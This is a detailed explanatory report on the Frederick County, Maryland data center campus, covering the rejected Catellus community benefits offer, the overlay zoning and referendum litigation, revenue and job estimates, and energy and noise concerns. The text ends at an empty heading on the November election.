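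The county could have made better arguments. Governments often make commitments that outlast an election, as when they borrow money for 20 years to build a school. Bill 19-05 also made DRRAs much less restrictive than the 25-year contract the old board signed a week before it ceased to exist. Future leaders would have kept their power over taxes, fees and every local law outside zoning, and the Council would have had to vote in public before the contract could begin.

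Still, the contract's effects would have lasted much longer than its term. A data center can stand for decades, and Catellus would have had a strong incentive to start as many as it could before the freeze ended. The council elected in 2034 would have regained zoning powers only over campus land where construction had not begun.

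## Why was the county bargaining over a campus it had already approved?

The county's 2021 approvals let the developer build, but gave the county little beyond the roads and utilities the campus would need. A county workgroup did not recommend that data center developers also provide community benefits until 2024, when this developer already had most of what it needed. Catellus still had reasons to negotiate. The approvals did not protect the whole property, and a zoning decision in January 2026 that opened more land to data centers was so unpopular that more than 21,000 voters signed a petition to overturn it.

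### Approval first, benefits later

When Frederick County explained the offer to residents, it mentioned an "already existing development agreement with Catellus established in 2021". Catellus joined the project three years later, so the agreement must have been with the earlier owners. It was almost certainly the APFO letter of understanding, which the Planning Commission approved on 15 December 2021 for 14 years. That letter covered roads and utilities, so it was not an obvious place to ask for a park or a training center.

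The letter was not final either. In August 2024 the developer asked the Planning Commission to approve a second amended version. Local developer Tom Natelli appeared for the owners, and some officials hoped that he and Catellus could be "a reset button" for the project, according to The Frederick News-Post's *Changes at Quantum Loophole* (2024). The amendment tied to the 2026 offer would have been at least the third.

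Meanwhile, the county had written its first data center law. Frederick County's *Critical Digital Infrastructure*, a one-page summary for residents, describes the 2022 law as "guardrails" that limited data centers to industrial land. But a subcommittee of the Data Centers Workgroup pointed out that the law also added data centers to the approved uses of that land. Any owner of industrial land in the county could now propose one.

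When Fitzwater formed the workgroup in June 2023, she also halted individual rezonings that could allow new data centers. Frederick County's *Data Centers Workgroup Recommends Updates to County Ordinance* (2024) says the group's 11 members worked for seven months. They came from local government, farming, organized labor, the technology industry and environmental groups, and Fitzwater asked them to learn from Loudoun County's experience in particular.

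In January 2024, the Planning Commission unanimously approved Rowan's site plan for a 777,151-square-foot data center, seven weeks before the Frederick County Data Centers Workgroup (2024) published its final report on 1 March. By then, the APFO approval covered the full 17.4 million square feet of data centers and about 822,000 square feet of offices.

The workgroup recommended that the county require developers to provide community benefits. One member, Faith Klareich, who chaired the county's Sustainability Commission, dissented from the sections on community benefits agreements and taxation. The recommendation was much easier to apply to future developers than to one with an approval lasting until 2035. The county's best chance to secure benefits from this campus would come when the developer wanted something new from the county.

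### The overlay zone

On 6 May 2025, Fitzwater and the County Council announced a compromise on where data centers could go. Frederick County's *Legislation Introduced to Limit Data Centers* (2025) describes legislation that would confine them to the area around the old smelter and to less than 1% of the county's land. All seven council members agreed to sponsor the bill. One of them, Steve McKay, had wanted a "floating zone", a zoning category that applies to no land until the Council grants it to a particular site. He accepted the compromise overlay because it also kept the Council in control.

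The agreement did not last. Jerry Donald, who represents the Adamstown area, had thanked Fitzwater for brokering the compromise. Four months later, when the Council passed the bill on 2 September 2025, he voted against it, as WFMD's *Frederick County Council Approves Data Centers Overlay Bill* reported. He said that his constituents opposed data centers.

The bill created the overlay zone as a legal category but left its boundaries to a separate map. Fitzwater's July 2025 proposal covered 2,566 acres, and the Planning Commission discussed three smaller versions of 2,219, 2,122 and 1,311 acres. The owners of two more properties asked to join the zone. One of those properties covered 138 acres and was under a farmland preservation easement.

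The Council made seven amendments to the Planning Commission's recommendation on 23 December 2025 and adopted the result on 20 January 2026 as Ordinance 26-01-001. According to WFRE's *Frederick County Approves Petition for Data Center Referendum*, the ordinance created a 2,614-acre zone and rezoned 838 acres of farmland for data centers. Stimpson (2026), in *How One Maryland Community Is Fighting Data Centers and Defending Democracy*, wrote that the zone was almost twice as large as the one the Commission had recommended. If so, the Commission must have recommended something close to the 1,311-acre version.

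The rezoning went further than Fitzwater's July proposal, which put farmland inside the zone but kept its agricultural zoning. Each owner would still have had to apply for industrial zoning, and the Council could have refused. It had refused such a request in May 2023 for the 222-acre Windridge property beside the campus, partly because planned changes to the surrounding area had not yet happened.

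The rezoning also made the county's five-for-one farmland policy more expensive. In May 2025 Fitzwater had applied it to any farmland rezoned in the overlay, according to WFMD's *Legislation To Limit Data Centers In Frederick County Introduced On Tuesday*. For 838 acres, that means preserving 4,190, and the $10.5 million in the Catellus offer would have provided about $2,500 per preserved acre.

### Did the county limit data centers or make room for them?

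The county argued that it had prevented sprawl. Data centers had been allowed on industrial land throughout the county, but the ordinance limited them to about 0.6% of the county's area, near existing pipes, power and fiber. Industrial sites elsewhere would stay open to other employers, such as life sciences companies. Conduit Street's *Judge Quashes Frederick Data Center Referendum Petition* noted that officials had spent months studying Loudoun County to avoid its problems.

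The area available for data centers around Adamstown had grown from roughly 1,600 to 2,600 acres. The Daily Record's *Frederick County data center referendum case goes to MD Supreme Court* reported that opponents expected higher utility bills, pressure on the water supply and new transmission lines.

Both sides had their facts right. The zone limited where in the county someone could propose a data center, but it increased the land available for them next to Adamstown. People near the smelter site could expect a project already under construction to grow, while someone living 15 miles away was protected from a project that might never have come. The promise to stay below 1% of the county's land was also not very demanding, since 1% is about 4,300 acres.

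Frederick County and Stimpson described the distance rule differently. The county promised to keep data centers at least 500 feet from residential neighborhoods and away from Carroll Manor Elementary School. Stimpson wrote that developers could build "within 500 feet" of neighborhoods, nursing homes and schools like Carroll Manor.

The county had marked much of the added farmland as a priority for preservation, but its preservation programs are voluntary, and the July proposal listed the priority land as "eligible, not preserved". The Daily Record's description of the added land as "previously protected" is therefore too strong for most of it.

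Besides adding land next door, the ordinance probably opened more of Catellus's existing site to data centers. In July 2025, the growth area around the smelter had 1,938 acres of industrial zoning, of which two other industrial parks took up 352. That left at most 1,586 acres for Quantum Maryland, LLC, which owned 2,122. At least 500 acres of the company's property therefore seem to have lacked the zoning for data centers until 2026, which left them out of the campus the county had already approved.

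### Listening sessions during a petition drive

The county had planned to ask residents about community benefits after the Council finished the map. Fitzwater held sessions with residents on 4 February 2026 in Frederick and on 12 February at St. Joseph on Carrollton Manor. They asked for support for schools, community spaces, lower utility costs and workforce training. The county passed their comments to Catellus, whose offer in September included something for each request, though the $5 million for community solar was less than 5% of the total.

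The Council weakened the county's position by granting the zoning Catellus wanted before the county began asking what it might get in return. The county might not have been able to make the zoning conditional on payments, but it could have negotiated while the size of the zone was still undecided.

Many residents did not want to discuss benefits. The day after the Council adopted the ordinance, the Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee submitted a draft petition to put the ordinance to a vote in November. Elizabeth Bauer, a retired human resources director, had organized the committee. The county's Election Director approved the form of the petition on 23 January. But she warned that her approval did not settle whether the ordinance could go to a referendum, and said the County Attorney had advised county leaders that it could not.

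The committee needed signatures from 7% of the county's registered voters, or 15,611 people, within about two months. More than 300 people signed up for its training, and volunteers went door to door and stood outside grocery stores through a snowy winter. Their supporters included environmental groups and the county's Farm Bureau. The League of Women Voters of Frederick County's *LWVFC Statement on Frederick County Data Center Development* encouraged members to consider signing.

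The committee delivered the petition on 19 March. Election officials counted 24,053 signatures and accepted 21,029, more than 9% of registered voters. (Fox 5 DC's *Frederick County data center fight heads toward referendum* put the total at 22,169 at delivery.) On 3 April, the Election Director certified the question for the November ballot.

The vote could have affected much more than the 1,000 added acres. The September 2025 bill allowed data centers only inside the overlay zone, and the January ordinance put land in that zone. If voters had rejected the ordinance and the bill had stayed in force, the county might have had no land open to new data centers until the Council adopted another map. Quinn Emanuel (2026), the law firm that represented Quantum Maryland, LLC, wrote that a successful referendum would have stopped even development already under way. That is doubtful for buildings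 that had visibly risen above ground, because they had vested rights, but most of the campus was at risk.

### The lawsuit

Seven companies and four voters asked the county's circuit court to overturn the certification. The companies included Quantum Maryland, three Rowan companies and Windridge Properties, which presumably owned the land the Council had refused to rezone in 2023.

Frederick County said they sued in March, Nature Forward said early April, and Stimpson said late April. March cannot be right for these cases, because they challenged a decision made on 3 April. The county may have been thinking of the petition, which the committee delivered in March. Early April is most likely, since Maryland normally gives challengers only ten days to seek review of such a decision.

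The court combined the five cases, and Judge James Bonifant announced on 18 June that the developers had won. The Frederick County Circuit Court's *Opinion and Order* (2026), dated 21 June, gave two grounds, either of which was enough to keep the question off the ballot.

One of the developers' arguments was that the ordinance was not a "law" open to referendum. The county charter lets voters challenge "a law, or part of a law, enacted pursuant to this Charter", with four exceptions, such as laws that impose a tax. Zoning is not among the exceptions, so the committee argued that voters could challenge the ordinance. The developers replied that the charter uses "law" only for measures that go through its own process for passing bills. The Council had instead adopted the map under the state's land use law.

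Bonifant thought both readings reasonable and looked at how the charter was drafted. The charter has a separate article on land use, which keeps the state's planning procedures in force. He also relied on a recording from December 2011, in which members of the board drafting the charter discussed referendums and zoning. They decided not to list zoning as an exception because they thought landowners and residents could already appeal zoning decisions, and they did not want to suggest that anything was changing. One member said that "you don't need to have a referendum on a zoning matter". Bonifant concluded that the drafters had meant to keep zoning out of referendums.

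That conclusion is open to question. When a law lists four exceptions, courts often assume there are no others. Voters approved the charter's text in 2012, and few can have known what the drafters said at a meeting the year before. Maryland's highest court also suggested in a 1976 case that comprehensive zoning should generally be open to referendum, though it left room for other legal limits. Still, the drafters discussed this exact question and answered it clearly.

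The other ground was the petition's maps. The charter requires every petition sheet to carry the "full and accurate text" of the law in question. The ordinance included two color maps, one with ten colors for different kinds of zoning. The committee had printed them smaller and in black and white, so the zones looked alike and nobody could read the street names. According to Quinn Emanuel, the committee's chairman admitted on the witness stand that a sheet he had picked himself "isn't fully legible". Bonifant held that people could not make an informed judgment about a zoning map without seeing which land it covered.

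The developers had also pointed to scripts that might have misled people into signing, but he found no evidence that volunteers had used them often enough to matter. He added that the committee's leaders had worked hard to follow the rules.

A committee could fix the maps next time by printing them in color, but if zoning ordinances are not "laws", no petition can put them to a vote in Frederick County unless the charter changes.

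The committee appealed directly to the state's highest court, which heard the case and ruled on 30 June, the day before the deadline for ballot language. In a brief order, *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* (2026), the court affirmed the whole judgment and promised to explain its reasons in a later opinion. That opinion does not appear to have been published yet, so it is unclear whether the justices fully agreed with Bonifant's reading of the charter.

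### What each side could still gain or lose

Fitzwater had hoped to announce an agreement with Catellus earlier in the year, but the county suspended the talks because of the lawsuit, without explaining further. One likely reason is that neither side could sensibly price an agreement without knowing whether the zone would survive. Negotiating with a company that was trying to keep a question off the ballot would also have looked bad. Immediately after the 30 June ruling, Fitzwater announced that the county would continue working on a deal. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Frederick County will limit new data center development* reported that she was also freezing new data center development.

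The interruption probably weakened the county's bargaining position. In the spring, Catellus faced a November vote that might have closed most of the campus to new data centers, and a generous agreement could have helped it win. By July, that risk was gone. But Catellus might not have committed $110 million in the spring, with the vote still ahead, or might have made its payments depend on the result.

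If the talks failed, the 2021 approval for 17.4 million square feet would still stand. This was the best argument for bargaining, because a deal could at least make the campus smaller and bring the neighbors extra money for a school or a park. The county's main concession would have been to give up most of its power to rezone the parts of the site that were not yet protected.

Catellus could have kept building without a deal too, but with less certainty. Its approvals were temporary. The site plan for a campus electrical substation that the Planning Commission considered in August 2024, for example, was to remain valid for only three years. A new map could also remove land from the overlay zone, and the court rulings did not prevent that. After those rulings, opponents could no longer overturn the zone directly and would have to elect officials who would shrink it. The next county election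 was due in November, and more than 21,000 people had just signed a petition, so Catellus had good reason to seek a contract that would bind whoever won.

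## What would the campus bring to the county and cost it, apart from the package?

Catellus projected that the finished campus would bring Frederick County about $215 million a year in taxes and fees, nearly twice the value of the one-time package. That is the highest of several estimates, and $65 million to $150 million a year looks more likely under current tax law. The county would not receive the full amount until at least 2035. In exchange, the region would have to find about as much electricity as two million homes use, and people near the campus would live with diesel generators and noise.

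### Where the $215 million comes from

Conduit Street attributed the projection to "an economic analysis cited by the developer". Nine months earlier, two residents, Steve and Blanca Poteat, had identified the analysis in a letter to the Council as an October 2025 study by the consulting firm HR&A, sponsored by Catellus. HR&A assumed a campus of 17.4 million square feet, finished in 2035. Catellus was therefore quoting the revenue from a larger campus than the one it was offering to build. If revenue is proportional to floor area, the smaller campus would bring in about $174 million.

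The Poteats compared this study with Sage Policy Group's *The Economic & Fiscal Impact of a Data Center Development* (2023), which the Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, had commissioned. Sage used the same modeling software and assumed a campus of 16 million square feet, but estimated only $41 million a year, starting in 2038.

Sage estimated the campus's taxable value at $3.56 billion by adding the value of the land to the cost of foundations, walls and roofs, which it put at $125 per square foot. The county's property tax of $1.06 per $100 would raise $37.7 million, and income tax from workers would add $3.2 million. Sage called its assumptions "extremely conservative", and they probably were, since other published estimates of building costs ran as high as $275 per square foot even before the inflation of the early 2020s.

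The campus would need a taxable value of about $20 billion to raise $215 million from property tax alone. The whole campus would cost about $24 billion to build, at around $10 million a megawatt and not counting the servers. HR&A's figure therefore seems plausible only if assessors treat most of the power and cooling equipment as part of the buildings, or if fees and income tax bring in much more than Sage expected.

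The closest thing to an independent estimate is the *Frederick County Data Center Tax Revenue Analysis* (2023), which the consulting firm MuniCap prepared for the county's Data Centers Workgroup. MuniCap repeated Sage's property tax figure, then valued the buildings by comparison with a Social Security Administration center in the county, which raised the estimate to $59.6 million.

A year later, the Maryland Tech Council commissioned Sage Policy Group's *The Economic Impact of Three Rowan Digital Infrastructure Developments in Frederick County* (2024). The three projects would bring the county about $19 million a year, according to the Tech Council's *New Analysis Shows Rowan's Data Centers Will Provide Major Boost*.

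| Estimate | Paid for by | Floor area (square feet) | County revenue a year | Per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage Policy Group, whole campus | Industry group | 16 million | $41 million | $2.56 |
| MuniCap, property tax only | County | 16 million | $59.6 million | $3.73 |
| Sage Policy Group, Rowan's projects | Industry group | 2.2 million | $19 million | $8.64 |
| HR&A, whole campus | Catellus | 17.4 million | $215 million | $12.36 |

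The Rowan study is probably the best guide, because it concerns specific buildings. Scaling its estimate by floor area to the campus's 17.4 million square feet gives about $150 million a year. But Rowan's buildings would use about a quarter of the campus's power on an eighth of its floor area, so they are probably worth more per square foot than the rest. Scaling by power gives about $73 million a year.

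The $110 million package equals about half a year's revenue under HR&A's projection, or nearly three years' under Sage's first one. The county would collect the taxes with or without a deal, so the package would have been extra money, but the deal might also have reduced those taxes. At HR&A's rate, the 3.3 million square feet that Catellus offered to give up would have brought in about $41 million a year, exceeding the package's value within three years. At Sage's first rate, the loss would be about $8 million a year. The county would lose this revenue only if Catellus would otherwise have built that space and the smaller campus held less equipment.

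### Money already received

The county has already collected recordation tax from the campus, which it charges when someone records a property sale or a mortgage. *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development* (Gibson, 2026) put the total at more than $50 million by July 2026. A February fact sheet from the Maryland Tech Council (2026) mentioned $35 million in county tax revenue for schools.

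The recordation tax rate is 1.4%, so $50 million implies about $3.6 billion in taxable sales and loans. Sage's 2023 estimate of $1.4 million for the entire construction period was clearly too low, because it counted only the original purchase of the land. But the county can't rely on this revenue once companies stop buying plots and borrowing against them.

The annual revenue is much less certain than the recordation money because it depends on data centers that have not opened yet. If about 8% of the campus opened each year, as Sage assumed, even HR&A's projection would give the county only about $17 million in the first year. The rest depends on a decade of strong demand for data centers and on the county continuing to allow them.

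Both studies also leave out the county's costs, according to the Poteats. New workers' children need school places, and a large industrial site needs roads and emergency services. The Poteats asked the Council to commission an independent study of costs and benefits before it enlarged the data center zone.

### Which taxes a data center pays

In Frederick County, a data center pays tax on its land and buildings but not on its servers. Servers would fall under the personal property tax, which MuniCap puts at $1.74 per $100 of value in Montgomery County and $2.17 in Washington County, Maryland.

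Frederick County levies no such tax on any business. It presumably wanted state permission to tax data centers in particular so that local shops and factories would stay exempt.

MuniCap estimated that the equipment tax would raise $66.9 million a year from the finished campus at a rate of $1.80, or $74.4 million at $2.00. Center Maryland's *Work group explores implementing personal property tax on data centers* (2023) put the potential additional revenue at $112.1 million, but that total includes $37.7 million in property tax that the county would collect anyway. Even without that money, eighteen months of the equipment tax would raise about as much as the whole package is worth.

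A later study of a proposed 300-megawatt data center in Prince George's County gives a sense of what Frederick is missing. Sage Policy Group (2025) estimated that the center would bring that county about $20 million a year, only $8 million of it from real property tax. Most of the rest would presumably come from equipment. At the same rate per megawatt, the Frederick campus would pay $64 million a year in real property tax.

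The state has also given up revenue through its 2020 sales tax exemption for data center equipment. The exemption was meant to make Maryland more competitive in attracting data centers, according to the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Quantum Loophole to develop innovative master planned data centers on site*. Sage's 2023 study put total investment in the campus at more than $25 billion, of which only about $2 billion was for buildings. At Maryland's standard 6% rate, the tax on the other $23 billion would be about $1.4 billion over the whole build-out. The state's actual loss is smaller if some of that investment would not have come to Maryland without the exemption.

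As of September, Governor Wes Moore planned to work with the legislature to repeal the sales tax exemption (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*). Frederick County would not receive the sales tax, which goes to the state, and it could lose some property tax if higher equipment costs slowed construction.

Sage also expected the campus to pay the state $197 million a year, but that figure seems to contain a large mistake. It includes $102.5 million from a charge of $0.00062 per kilowatt-hour of electricity. To owe that much, the campus would have to use about 165 billion kilowatt-hours a year, eight times what 2.4 gigawatts can deliver. At 2.4 gigawatts, the charge would raise about $13 million, and the state's total would fall to about $107 million.

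### The comparison with Loudoun County

Frederick can't expect revenue like Loudoun County's from a similar amount of building unless it gets a similar tax on equipment. Loudoun, which supporters of data centers often cite, got roughly 30% of its local revenue from the industry by 2023. It taxes equipment at $4.20 per $100 of value, more than twice the rates MuniCap tested for Frederick. On MuniCap's valuation, Loudoun's rate would raise about $156 million a year from the Frederick campus's equipment, which is not taxed now.

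Equipment taxes are also less steady than taxes on buildings. Prince William County (2022), another Virginia county with many data centers, found that companies were taking longer to fill their buildings with equipment and keeping it longer. Both trends reduce revenue, because the effective tax rate falls as equipment ages. MuniCap apparently allowed for this, since it valued equipment at $581 per square foot but its revenue figures imply a taxable value of about $232.

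Frederick could still become dependent on the industry. Sage's $41 million was equivalent to 3.8% of the county's revenue in the 2022 fiscal year. HR&A's $215 million, nearly all of it from one site, would be about 20% of that revenue. A future council might then hesitate to restrict the campus even if no contract prevented it from doing so.

### How many jobs?

Most of the 9,800 ongoing jobs in the Catellus projection would be outside the campus. According to the Poteats, HR&A expected 4,200 people to work on the site. The remaining 5,600 would be at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their wages.

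Even 4,200 workers looks high. That is about one for every 4,100 square feet, and the Poteats wrote that the figure came from a "traffic engineer". Traffic studies often overestimate because they are meant to ensure that roads can handle the traffic. Sage assumed one job per 9,370 square feet and Rowan one per 7,500, according to Government Technology. Sage's later study put Rowan's three projects at 275 workers, or one per 8,000 square feet. At that density, the full campus would employ about 2,200 people and the smaller one about 1,800.

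County residents hold about 45% of the existing jobs on the campus, so perhaps 1,000 residents would work there once it is complete. Pay averages nearly $100,000 a year in the Rowan study.

The construction figures vary just as much. The Poteats reported that HR&A estimated 122,000 jobs and Sage estimated 48,000. Sage's model counts each year of work as one job, so an electrician who stays for ten years counts as ten jobs. Spread over 15 years, HR&A's total comes to about 8,100 workers at a time, which matches the Maryland Tech Council's figure for construction jobs at the campus.

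### Electricity for two million homes

If the campus ran at 2.4 gigawatts all year, it would use about 21 billion kilowatt-hours, as much as two million average American homes. Maryland has fewer than 2.5 million households. Its only nuclear plant, Calvert Cliffs, produces about three-quarters as much power as the campus would need. Rowan and Aligned's projects alone could use as much electricity as 750,000 homes.

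The companies would pay for this electricity themselves, as the Maryland Tech Council emphasizes. A 2025 state law, the Next Generation Energy Act, also requires large data centers to pay a special rate that helps pay for grid improvements. This should protect other customers from some of the cost of connecting the campus.

A special rate for data centers in Maryland does not protect other customers from higher prices across the region. Maryland belongs to a grid that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and its operator, PJM, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM sets the price of this capacity at auction, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. When demand grows faster than supply, the price rises for everyone. PJM needs roughly 135,000 megawatts of capacity, so an increase of $10 per megawatt per day costs customers in the region about $490 million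 a year.

Frederick's residents would face some of this increase even without the campus, because data centers in Virginia push up the same regional price. Rejecting one campus would help only a little, and the benefit would be spread across the region.

The Maryland Tech Council argues that data centers can lower bills instead. It cites research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that found that average power prices fell, after inflation, in the states where data centers had increased demand the most. It also says that households in Northern Virginia pay about 10% less than the national average for transmission. The argument makes sense where a grid has spare capacity, since more customers then share its fixed costs, but the evidence is weaker for a region that has to build new power plants and lines to keep up with demand.

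Maryland passed the Utility RELIEF Act in 2026 to try to ease utility bills (*Maryland's new energy law intertwines with data center boom*, 2026). The only help with electricity costs in the community benefits package was $5 million for community solar.

New transmission lines are another worry. The energy company PSEG has proposed the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, a high-voltage line of about 67 miles that would cross farmland in Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties and end at a substation near Adamstown. PJM ordered the line for the needs of the wider grid, including demand from data centers in Virginia, so the Frederick campus is not the only reason for it. The state's Public Service Commission decides whether PSEG may build it. In July 2026, Fitzwater ordered data center developers to register their expected energy use with the commission before the county would process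 their plans. The order gives the state better information without giving the county a say over the line.

### Generators and noise

Most data centers rely on diesel generators when the grid fails. A large generator produces about 3 megawatts, so backing up the whole campus would take at least 800, plus spares. One resident warned the Council of "over a thousand", which is a reasonable estimate. The generators would normally run only during tests and outages, but their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which harm the lungs. The pollution would be worst if an outage forced hundreds to run at once.

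The state issues the air permits. In a letter dated 31 December 2025, *Emissions Unit Construction Activity Prior to Issuance of Air Permit*, the Maryland Department of the Environment told Rowan to immediately stop work on the generators at Bauxite I. Inspectors had seen concrete foundations for them, along with electrical conduit and transformers. Amazon had applied for a permit, but the state had not yet decided on it, and Rowan had not applied.

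The letter imposed no fine but warned that failure to comply would be a violation. Rowan could continue work on the building's core and shell. No generator had polluted the air yet, so the direct harm was small. But pouring foundations before a permit is issued makes it more awkward for the state to refuse the permit or ask for a different layout. Given the letter, Quinbrook's description of Bauxite I as "fully delivered" in late 2025 also seems overstated.

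Noise would be more constant, because cooling fans hum steadily day and night. Generators add to it during tests. Maryland limits noise at homes to 65 decibels during the day and 55 at night. Sound from a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a machine that measures 65 decibels at 100 feet would measure about 51 at 500 feet, the county's minimum distance from residential neighborhoods. Hundreds of fans spread across a long roof are louder, and their noise fades more slowly. The earth banks in the package would have helped where they blocked the direct path to a house, but they do less against low-pitched sound and fans on high roofs.

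### Homes, farmland and fires

The two sides disagree about house prices. The Poteats quoted the economic consultant Peter Michael, who estimated that a $400,000 home would lose $35,000 in value a mile from the proposed zone and more than $48,000 at half a mile. He put the total damage at $162 million. The Maryland Tech Council cites a George Mason University study that found higher average prices for homes closer to data centers in Northern Virginia.

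Neither is very convincing for Adamstown. Northern Virginia's data centers are near highways and well-paid jobs, which raise property prices with or without a data center next door. The Poteats' letter also says the damage would mean about $18 million in lost property tax. At the county's rate, a $162 million drop in value would cost about $1.7 million a year, so the losses would take more than ten years to reach $18 million.

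Most of the farmland loss comes from the county's enlarged zone, because Catellus's own site was already meant for industry. The package would have paid to protect farmland elsewhere. Some residents also worried that allowing data centers on land under a preservation easement would encourage other owners to challenge their easements in court.

A woman who lives next to the Amazon site asked the county for an evacuation route and better training for firefighters. The site's emergency entrance is within 50 feet of her driveway. She attached an article reporting that in Loudoun, emergency calls to data centers were nearly three times as likely to be for fires as for medical help. The package would have provided a $1 million fire engine, but the county's summary mentions neither training nor an evacuation plan.

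### The state's impact analysis

Maryland ordered a study of the likely environmental, energy and economic effects of data centers. The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025) assigns the work to the state's environment department, its energy administration and the University of Maryland's business school. The legislature's research staff would then combine their work into one report.

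Legislators overrode Moore's veto of the bill in a special session in late 2025, according to the Maryland General Assembly. The report was due on 1 September 2026, the day Catellus made its offer, but it does not appear to have been published by early December.

The delay matters in Frederick because Fitzwater tied her pause on new applications to this analysis. The extended pause ends on 1 July 2027, one day after the law that ordered the study expires. If the county had accepted the offer in September, it would have frozen the zoning of Maryland's largest data center campus before seeing the state's evidence. A statewide study may also include little about a single site, so the county could still need the local analysis the Poteats asked for.

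### What the county could have asked for

The county could not have used a contract with Catellus to set the regional price of power, choose the route of a transmission line or create an equipment tax, and the state would still have controlled air permits. But a developer can agree to stricter limits than a permit requires. The county could have asked for cleaner generator engines, fixed hours for testing them, or a noise limit at the edge of the campus with public monitoring. It could also have asked for a cap on power use, which would have limited the number of generators.

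The county's summary of the offer includes none of these limits. They would have been harder for Catellus to promise than money, because other companies build and run the data centers. Catellus could write them into future land sales, but Rowan and Aligned already had projects under way and would have had to agree separately.

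## Why was the offer rejected, and what is the position now?

County Executive Jessica Fitzwater rejected the offer after hearing residents' concerns, according to Gibson. Thirteen days earlier, she had presented it as an achievement. She won reelection in November, but voters also chose a council with at least two opponents of the enlarged data center zone. Construction can continue where the county has already approved buildings, but the county will not accept applications for new ones before July 2027.

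### Fourteen days in September

Catellus filed its application on Tuesday, 1 September, and the county announced the package the same day. Frederick Pulse quoted Fitzwater calling the deal "good, responsive government" and what the people of the county "expect and deserve".

The county had scheduled an open house on data centers in Adamstown for the next evening and another in Urbana for 9 September. *Frederick County Schedules Public Open Houses on Data Center Regulations* (Key, 2026) had announced both in July, before there was an offer. Staff from the planning, public works, health, emergency and fire departments would answer questions, but the events would not include formal public comment.

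Frederick County said Fitzwater had set the comment period to give staff time to review the application and let residents respond around the time of the open houses. The ten days included Labor Day weekend, which left seven working days. People at the Adamstown session had little more than a day beforehand to read the draft contract. If the county kept to the format it announced in July, anyone who objected at either event still had to write to the county separately.

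Attention soon moved from the benefits to the freeze. On 2 September, Conduit Street described the investments and the smaller campus but did not mention that the county would freeze its zoning. A day later, WCBM led with how long the rules would stay fixed, which was eight to thirteen years. The county's account of its February listening sessions covers the benefits residents wanted but does not mention a freeze, so many people may have first heard of it that week.

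Opponents held a rally outside the Urbana open house. The speakers included Louisa Conklin, the Democratic candidate for the council district that includes Adamstown, according to a photo caption in Willis. The comment period closed the next day.

The county's comment page doesn't show how many people responded or what they wrote, so it is hard to tell whether most of them objected to the freeze, the amounts of money, or data centers in any form. The referendum petition, with 21,029 valid signatures, is a better measure of local opposition, but its signers were objecting to the zone, months before anyone saw the offer.

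Fitzwater announced the rejection on Monday, 14 September, when only one full working day had passed since the comment period closed. Her staff could read comments as they arrived, so the quick decision doesn't mean she ignored them, but it left no time to seek better terms from Catellus.

### The reasons for the rejection

The county gave little explanation in its written announcement. It described the decision as part of "a broader effort to manage growth and development", according to Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). It also said the longer pause would let it evaluate the effects of data centers before approving more, and directed residents to a video statement by Fitzwater. Gibson's report the next morning mentioned residents' concerns but did not list them. Neither account includes a response from Catellus.

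Wanting to study the effects first is a good argument against the deal. A county that has stopped taking applications because it is unsure how data centers will affect it should hesitate to freeze the zoning of its largest data center site for eight years. But the argument was just as good on 1 September, when the pause had already been in force for two months, so it can't explain on its own why Fitzwater praised the deal and then rejected it two weeks later.

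The main change was the public reaction. The county had told residents that it might revise the benefits and could hold more comment periods, so Fitzwater had ways to satisfy people who wanted a bigger park or firmer payment dates. An outright rejection makes more sense as a response to people who did not want this kind of contract at all. For example, more money would not have answered the objection about binding future councils, because Catellus was offering the money in exchange for the freeze.

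The timing was also awkward. If Fitzwater had accepted the application on 14 September, the Planning Commission and the Council would have had about twelve weeks to finish their reviews before the next council took office in early December. A vote within that time would have let departing members help bind the county for eight years, much as the outgoing board did with the Blentlinger contract in 2014. A later vote would have fallen to the new council, which might have been less friendly.

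Observers had already asked whether the election influenced Fitzwater when she ordered the July pause, about a week after the primaries. Rick Weldon, a former county commissioner who heads the county's Chamber of Commerce, said in WTOP's *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026), "That's called reading the tea leaves and reacting." Fitzwater had been unopposed in her own primary. Her spokesperson, Hope Morris, attributed the pause to the court ruling that kept the referendum off the ballot, and said that many residents still had concerns.

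Both explanations fit the dates, because the ruling came a day before the order. Weldon spoke two months before the rejection. In late October, Willis wrote more generally that Frederick's leaders were "learning the hard way" about the politics of data centers. Fitzwater may have dropped the unpopular deal because residents persuaded her or because they were about to vote, and the available evidence does not show which mattered more to her.

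### The June primaries

Fitzwater had good reason to know how strongly voters felt. In the June Democratic primary for the Council's two countywide seats, Council President Brad Young finished third of four and lost his place. Kai Hagen, a former council member who opposes the Adamstown development, told WTOP that voters saw Young as the "face" of the decision to enlarge the zone. Weldon had "no doubt" that data centers played a significant role in the primaries.

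The most successful candidate was Tiffany Grant, a newcomer who opposed the new zoning because it would use up farmland. In the Adamstown district, Conklin defeated Jenn Alcorn, whom Fitzwater supported. Conklin had moved to the county in 2022 and said she had not intended to run for office until this issue came up. She promised to regulate and tax data centers, slow or stop new approvals, and reverse the Council's rezoning of farmland.

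Alcorn defended the zone, saying it reduced the total land open to data centers, set new standards for them, and would bring in business taxes that could relieve residents. She complained that her opponents had spent six months labeling her "pro-data center" although she had always wanted safeguards. Her argument, which was much the same as the county's, failed in the district with the most data center land.

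The results in Frederick were mixed. Renee Knapp, who also supported the larger zone, won the second at-large nomination. Conklin was running for the seat of Jerry Donald, who had already voted against the overlay bill in 2025, so her victory did not necessarily change that seat's vote on data centers.

Stronger evidence comes from Calvert County, in southern Maryland, where Amazon was considering a data center near the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant. In April, the county's commissioners voted 3–2 against a pause on data centers, and all three in the majority lost their Republican primaries in June. One of the winners ran on the slogan "Stop the Data Centers", but another was open to a data center at the plant and mainly criticized the county's secrecy.

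Momentum Maryland, a super PAC (a group that can spend almost unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), spent more than $43,000 on mailers supporting Alcorn, Young and Knapp, but only Knapp won. All of the group's $190,000 came from a corporation with a similar name and a post office box in Washington. WTOP did not identify who was behind the corporation, so it is unclear whether data center companies were involved. Alcorn said her campaign had no contact with the group.

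### The November election

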